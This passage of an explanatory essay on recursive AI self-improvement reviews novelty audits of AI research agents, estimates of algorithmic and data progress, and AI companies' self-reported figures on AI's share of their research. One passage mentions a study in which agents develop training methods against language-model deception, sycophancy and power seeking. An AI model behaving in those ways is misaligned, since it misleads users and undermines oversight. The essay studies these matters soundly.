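Bhushan and colleagues did score people's solutions, using ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. They had between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for each competition. For each new solution, they used embeddings to find the closest human ones, and GPT-5 rated from 0 to 4 how far the new one departed from them.

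| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| People who won bronze medals | 0.29 |
| People who won silver medals | 0.52 |
| People who won gold medals | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two agent systems | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| AI solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were about twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 21% of its runs did well enough to win any medal. Among people, those who won higher medals had more novel solutions. For the agents, changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in performance. In one run on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, GPT-5 reached the highest novelty rating by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

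The last row of the table gives the ratings for sensible solutions to one competition that the researchers scored against the human solutions to another, which had a different kind of data. These solutions got the highest ratings because they had nothing to do with the problem. A high score therefore means that a solution is unlike the human ones, either because it is original or because it fits the problem poorly. The human medallists also had good reason to stay close to earlier entries, because they wrote their solutions after the competitions had ended, when they could see what had worked.

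Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared AI's methods with specialists' methods on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and built on one another's results.

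For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise ideas after seeing results. On all seven behaviours, the best AI method removed more of the bad behaviour than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the researchers.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky measurements, while the people got one attempt each. The result still suggests that many quick trials can be worth more than a good first idea. When the researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas, those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

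A language model also scored the novelty of both groups' ideas for two of the behaviours. The human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the winning AI methods scored 39 and 42. By this measure the agents were as original as the specialists, but the scores depend on the judge, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much judges can differ.

### Making originality a requirement

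Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could test a method only if the judge rated it sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking, well above those of the human ideas. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Part of the agents' usual lack of originality therefore came from what the researchers had asked them to do.

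*CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) built such a rule into an evolutionary search for algorithms, including optimizers. A language model reviews each candidate after testing. The candidate can become a parent of later ones only if the reviewer judges it correct and original and it scores above the median of its generation. Even an optimizer that trains a network to a very low loss doesn't qualify if the reviewer considers it too close to a known one. The system instead asks a language model to change it by borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields.

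The reviewer sees the candidate, its test results and its parents' records. Its knowledge of earlier work presumably comes from its training, so it is a weaker check than a reviewer that searches the literature. It might reject a useful method that merely resembles an old one if it is strict, or pass an existing method it has never come across if it is lenient.

Mroueh and colleagues describe two results from another search as geometric breakthroughs. The search was for better ways to mix parallel streams of information inside a Transformer. It produced one method based on rotations and another based on hyperbolic geometry, then combined them. The test used a small model trained on the text of Shakespeare. Mathematicians have long known both kinds of geometry. Under Li and colleagues' instructions, a transfer from another field is a possible sign of novelty, but a stricter judge could call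 it recombination.

### Unpublished research questions

In all of these studies, people had already turned the problem into a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a test without such a score. The researchers chose two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, so the agents could not have read the answers in training. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

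The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. The test covered only two papers, and authors may be hard to convince with an approach unlike their own. It also had no human comparison, such as another research group given the same question and six days. The result still suggests a gap between carrying out experiments and deciding which experiments would answer an open question. Scored benchmarks largely hide this gap because their designers have already made that decision.

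### What a low rate of novelty implies

These audits measure how often AI produces new methods, whereas the argument from algorithmic complexity implies that some outcomes are impossible. Three novel solutions out of 252 are few, but if we accept them as original, they are enough to count against a claim like Lovelace's that a machine can't originate anything.

These audits have little bearing on the numbered argument, because novelty and description length are different properties. One solution in Li and colleagues' study sped up a search engine by combining about twelve known techniques, which takes a lot of code, while LongCat's novel solution amounts to a short list of bits. Premise 1 would still hold for closed systems even if every solution had been novel, and premise 3 would be no better supported if none had been.

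A low rate of novel solutions does matter for how fast AI could improve itself. Li and colleagues' evaluation cost about $100,000 in model use, or at most about $33,000 for each novel solution they confirmed. A developer could not count on getting more new ideas at a steady rate by paying for more runs, because the agents' attempts are not independent. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, training the model on its own corrected answers. A thousand more runs would probably have produced mostly methods of the same kind, unless the researchers had required novelty.

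It is also too early to tell whether better models will be more original. None of the three novel solutions came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the models with the highest peak scores. But this would happen about 36% of the time if all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel solution.

Finally, a system can improve a more able one without a new method. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general ability. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, raised Opus's score on an automated test of its behaviour to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. People designed the test,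 which covered only ten behaviours, not general ability.

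## Records of AI development: computation, data, algorithms and AI's own share

A developer can make a more capable successor to a model by training it with more computation, better data or better algorithms. Independent researchers have used public data to study how much each of these has contributed to real models. Almost all the figures on how much of the development work AI already does come from the companies that sell the models.

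### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that computation falls to a third each year, a score that took 9 units takes 3 units after one year and 1 unit after two. A developer who still uses 9 units after two years gets a result that would have taken 81 units with the old methods.

Researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they collect models, estimate the computation that went into each, and note its scores and release date. They then credit algorithms with whatever improvement the extra computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting all the inputs. The improvement credited to algorithms therefore also includes gains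 from better data, better-tuned settings and careful engineering.

The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress in language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an annual reduction by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8. The paper also found that growth in computation had contributed even more to performance than algorithmic progress had.

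Later estimates put the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level of ability higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which Anson Ho also worked, puts it at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less computation than any earlier model. The median across levels of ability is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold in the following year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviews these studies and gives Ho's best guess of tenfold.

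| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (recalculated with newer data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (best guess) |

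A threefold annual fall in computation compounds to a factor of 9 over two years, and a sixtyfold annual fall compounds to a factor of 3,600.

Part of the difference comes from what the studies count. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards, and this stage has become much more important since 2023. MIRI's figures include some post-training, while Ho and colleagues left it out. None of the studies captures it fully, because developers publish little about how much computation it takes.

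Catching up can also be faster than leading, because a developer who wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT and took about 3% of the computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't help anyone pass the best model. It also can't fully explain the rapid progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found it.

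The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that one comparison to a full year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million. Many developers tune their models to the benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Ho and colleagues' statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Ho now accepts a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that this could have overstated the rate of progress by up to a factor of nine.

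*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures: the eight-month halving time, which concerns the computation for training; a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a figure of about threefold based on the falling price of using models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measure different things.

### Gains that grow with scale

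Methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small Transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the older version needed to reach the same quality. The components included activation functions, optimizers and the rule that changes the size of the learning steps during training.

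Each of these changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When the researchers made all the changes together, they saved only a factor of 7.9, because the gains overlapped. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token raise the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

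Most of the missing factor seems to come from changes that save more as computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target. Extrapolating the trend to the computation used for notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

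The other large contribution came from a rule for dividing computation between the size of the network and the amount of text. Kaplan scaling, a rule OpenAI researchers published in 2020, led developers to build networks too large for the text they trained on. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

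The remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6, and the product of all three factors is about 3,360. The original estimate is 6.5 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

The new scaling rule bears on premise 3 of the numbered argument. Developers who used it to choose the network's size and the amount of text got better models from the same computation. Because the rule only sets those two numbers, it adds almost nothing to the length of the designers' code, although the text can add bits to the weights.

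These findings also undermine the idea of a single rate of progress. If developers train ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parts for each token, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But the same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress relative to those is zero.

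Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and, as Epoch AI points out, extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. To check how much this matters, the researchers changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

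For recursive self-improvement, the result suggests that better algorithms may do little without more computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also grows. They add that the result may not hold when computation is fixed. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were expanding, and might otherwise have looked for other kinds.

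It also makes automated searches harder to interpret. Systems such as ASI-Arch and AgentNAS test their designs on small networks, where an idea that helps only at large scale would look ordinary. They can also select ideas that stop helping at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### How much of the progress is data

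AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the word "algorithmic" is misleading because most of this progress comes from better data. He compares two openly available language models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are almost identical, yet Qwen3 does far better. He attributes this to its training data, which include large amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions chosen to match what people test, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

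Millidge also cites spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, mostly, as far as he could tell, from AI developers. Specialists write questions with model answers for these companies and build copies of websites where AI agents can practise. He sees this as a partial return to the expert systems of earlier decades, when specialists put their knowledge directly into code. He allows for exceptions, including new methods of reinforcement learning, and thinks algorithms may have begun to contribute more.

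The person who posted *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* online first cited the study by Gundlach and colleagues as support, but withdrew the claim after commenters pointed out that the study attributes most of the historical gain to changes other than data. One of the study's co-authors replied that it measures how well models predict text, not how well they do on tests of ability, so it doesn't settle how much data contributed to ability. The essay and the study can both be right, because data chosen to improve performance on particular tasks may have little effect on how accurately models predict text in general.

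Millidge had suggested settling the matter by training old and new recipes on old and new data with equal computation. Patel and Han (2026) did this for the years 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year they took one public training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. The first collection was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The last, UltraFineWeb, starts from a scan of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages likely to improve a model. They scored the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

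At the largest size tested, the new data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and the new recipes by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold product of the separate savings, so these gains overlapped as well. The combined annual rate is also well below the threefold rate found by Ho and colleagues.

The researchers give reasons not to apply the ratio to the largest models. A small network can't hold much, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which has room for text of mixed quality. Many changes in architecture prevent training from failing at larger sizes but don't save computation at a given size, so they appear to achieve little in an experiment that uses only small models. Most of the data collections were also selected from the same scans of the web, which limits how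 much further selection can help.

If Patel and Han's result holds at scale, premise 2 is even less relevant to how real models improve. Most of the improvement came from choosing better text, which is outside information, and a trained model did some of the choosing. The data might also be easier for AI to improve than the architecture. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many changes to the data by training on different versions and comparing the results.

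### What AI companies report about AI's own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed account a developer has given of AI's part in making its successors. It says that the company cannot yet hand the whole process over to AI and that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. It cites some public benchmarks, but its figures on work inside the company are self-reported, and Claude, Anthropic's model, produced some of the ratings.

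| Figure | Source of the rating | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Anthropic's records | Share of work |
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Anthropic's records | Volume |
| Staff produced about 4 times as much with AI (median) | 130 employees' own estimates | Speed |
| Claude made a small training program run 52 times faster | Measured running time | Speed |
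| Claude agents closed 97% of a gap in a safety problem, people 23% | Measured score | Finding methods |
| Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time | Claude | Judgement |

The first three figures show that people at Anthropic get more done, not that AI has new ideas. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code, not their value. It surveyed employees in March 2026 and says the true gain then was probably somewhat below fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite two outside studies that give reason for caution about such estimates, both from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In a 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced software developers slower, and in a 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

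The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks. The average speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Because this is an outside test, improvement is easy to interpret. But the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real gain in training speed. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's work for Google made one routine 23% faster but shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

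Two of the figures bear more directly on whether AI can find new methods. In one project, agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weaker model's own result and the stronger model's result when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. No one compared the method with the literature in the way the novelty audits did.

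For the figure on judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated Claude's choice better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly, the comparison favours Claude, and the trend from one model to the next is more informative than the percentages themselves. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

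Newer figures from September 2026 are also self-reported. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The label covers work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure measures how much work people delegate to Claude, not its share of the new ideas. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

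OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, says that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people setting the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, faster coding has not yet brought a matching gain in research.

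### How much depends on rare ideas

In response to the objection that choosing problems matters most, Anthropic argues that ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as developers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so even if people keep choosing the direction, each of them can now steer far more of it.

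Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction seems to contradict Anthropic's view, because a single idea, the Transformer, accounts for 72% of the gain until 2023. They conclude that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refinements. But when the Transformer was invented in 2017, it reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 77 at the scale of that year. That factor grew to 352 because developers kept using more computation, which took a great deal of the incremental work that Anthropic describes. Patel and Han's results on data also support Anthropic's view. An AI that never had an idea as good as the Transformer could still help to make better successors, though the largest steps might require a person or a more original system.

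If AI does 80% of a project and people do the rest, speeding up AI's part can make the project at most five times faster, even if AI finishes that part instantly. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into this limit. Claude writes so much code that checking it has become a bottleneck, and the company now uses Claude for part of the checking.

### The strength of the feedback loop

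Better AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become self-sustaining, with progress accelerating even without more researchers or computation. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds one.

1. The return to research says how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
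2. The response of research to AI says how much research effort rises when AI becomes more able. Nobody has measured it.
3. The response of ability to efficiency says how much more able models become when algorithms improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, each 2.7-fold increase in training computation adds about 6.5 points. The researchers assume that an equal gain in efficiency does the same.

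The condition becomes 1 × r × 6.5 > 1, where r is the second number. It holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate r, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed a productivity gain of about zero from the earlier model and a fourfold gain from the later one, as Anthropic's employees had estimated. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

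At that strength, each gain leads to a further gain a little over half as large. A 10% improvement in efficiency would lead in time to a further 5.5%, then 3%, and so on, for a total of about 24%. Progress would be faster than without AI, but the gains would grow from round to round only above the threshold.

The calculation is rough, and changing one assumption can reverse its result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, instead of threefold, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the employees estimated their own output, and people's work is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers' work has the same weight in research, a fourfold gain for people is a gain of only about 3% per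 point for research as a whole, which falls short of either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, one sign that AI's role in AI development is growing. The share must have been at most 1% at the start, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase shows how much more the company relies on AI, but not how much its research gained from it.

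Computation may limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments and similar work. If testing ideas requires large experiments, a laboratory with many more automated researchers would soon run short of computation. Epoch AI reaches a similar view by studying scale. Faster algorithmic progress makes a runaway loop look more likely, but if much of that progress came from using more computation, research alone can't sustain the loop. On balance, Ho thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out.

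*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that the need for data would slow an accelerating loop but not stop it. The logarithmic limit on closed systems also does not apply to a loop that takes in new data.

Progress could also accelerate in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to progress fastest on tasks where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. These gains may run out quickly, since a routine that already runs at half its greatest possible speed can only become twice as fast. Gains in training methods that raise general ability would matter more but are harder to check. The researchers ask developers to publish what share of their technical advances AI has produced, because the existing figures on code, time and delegation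 do not measure that share.
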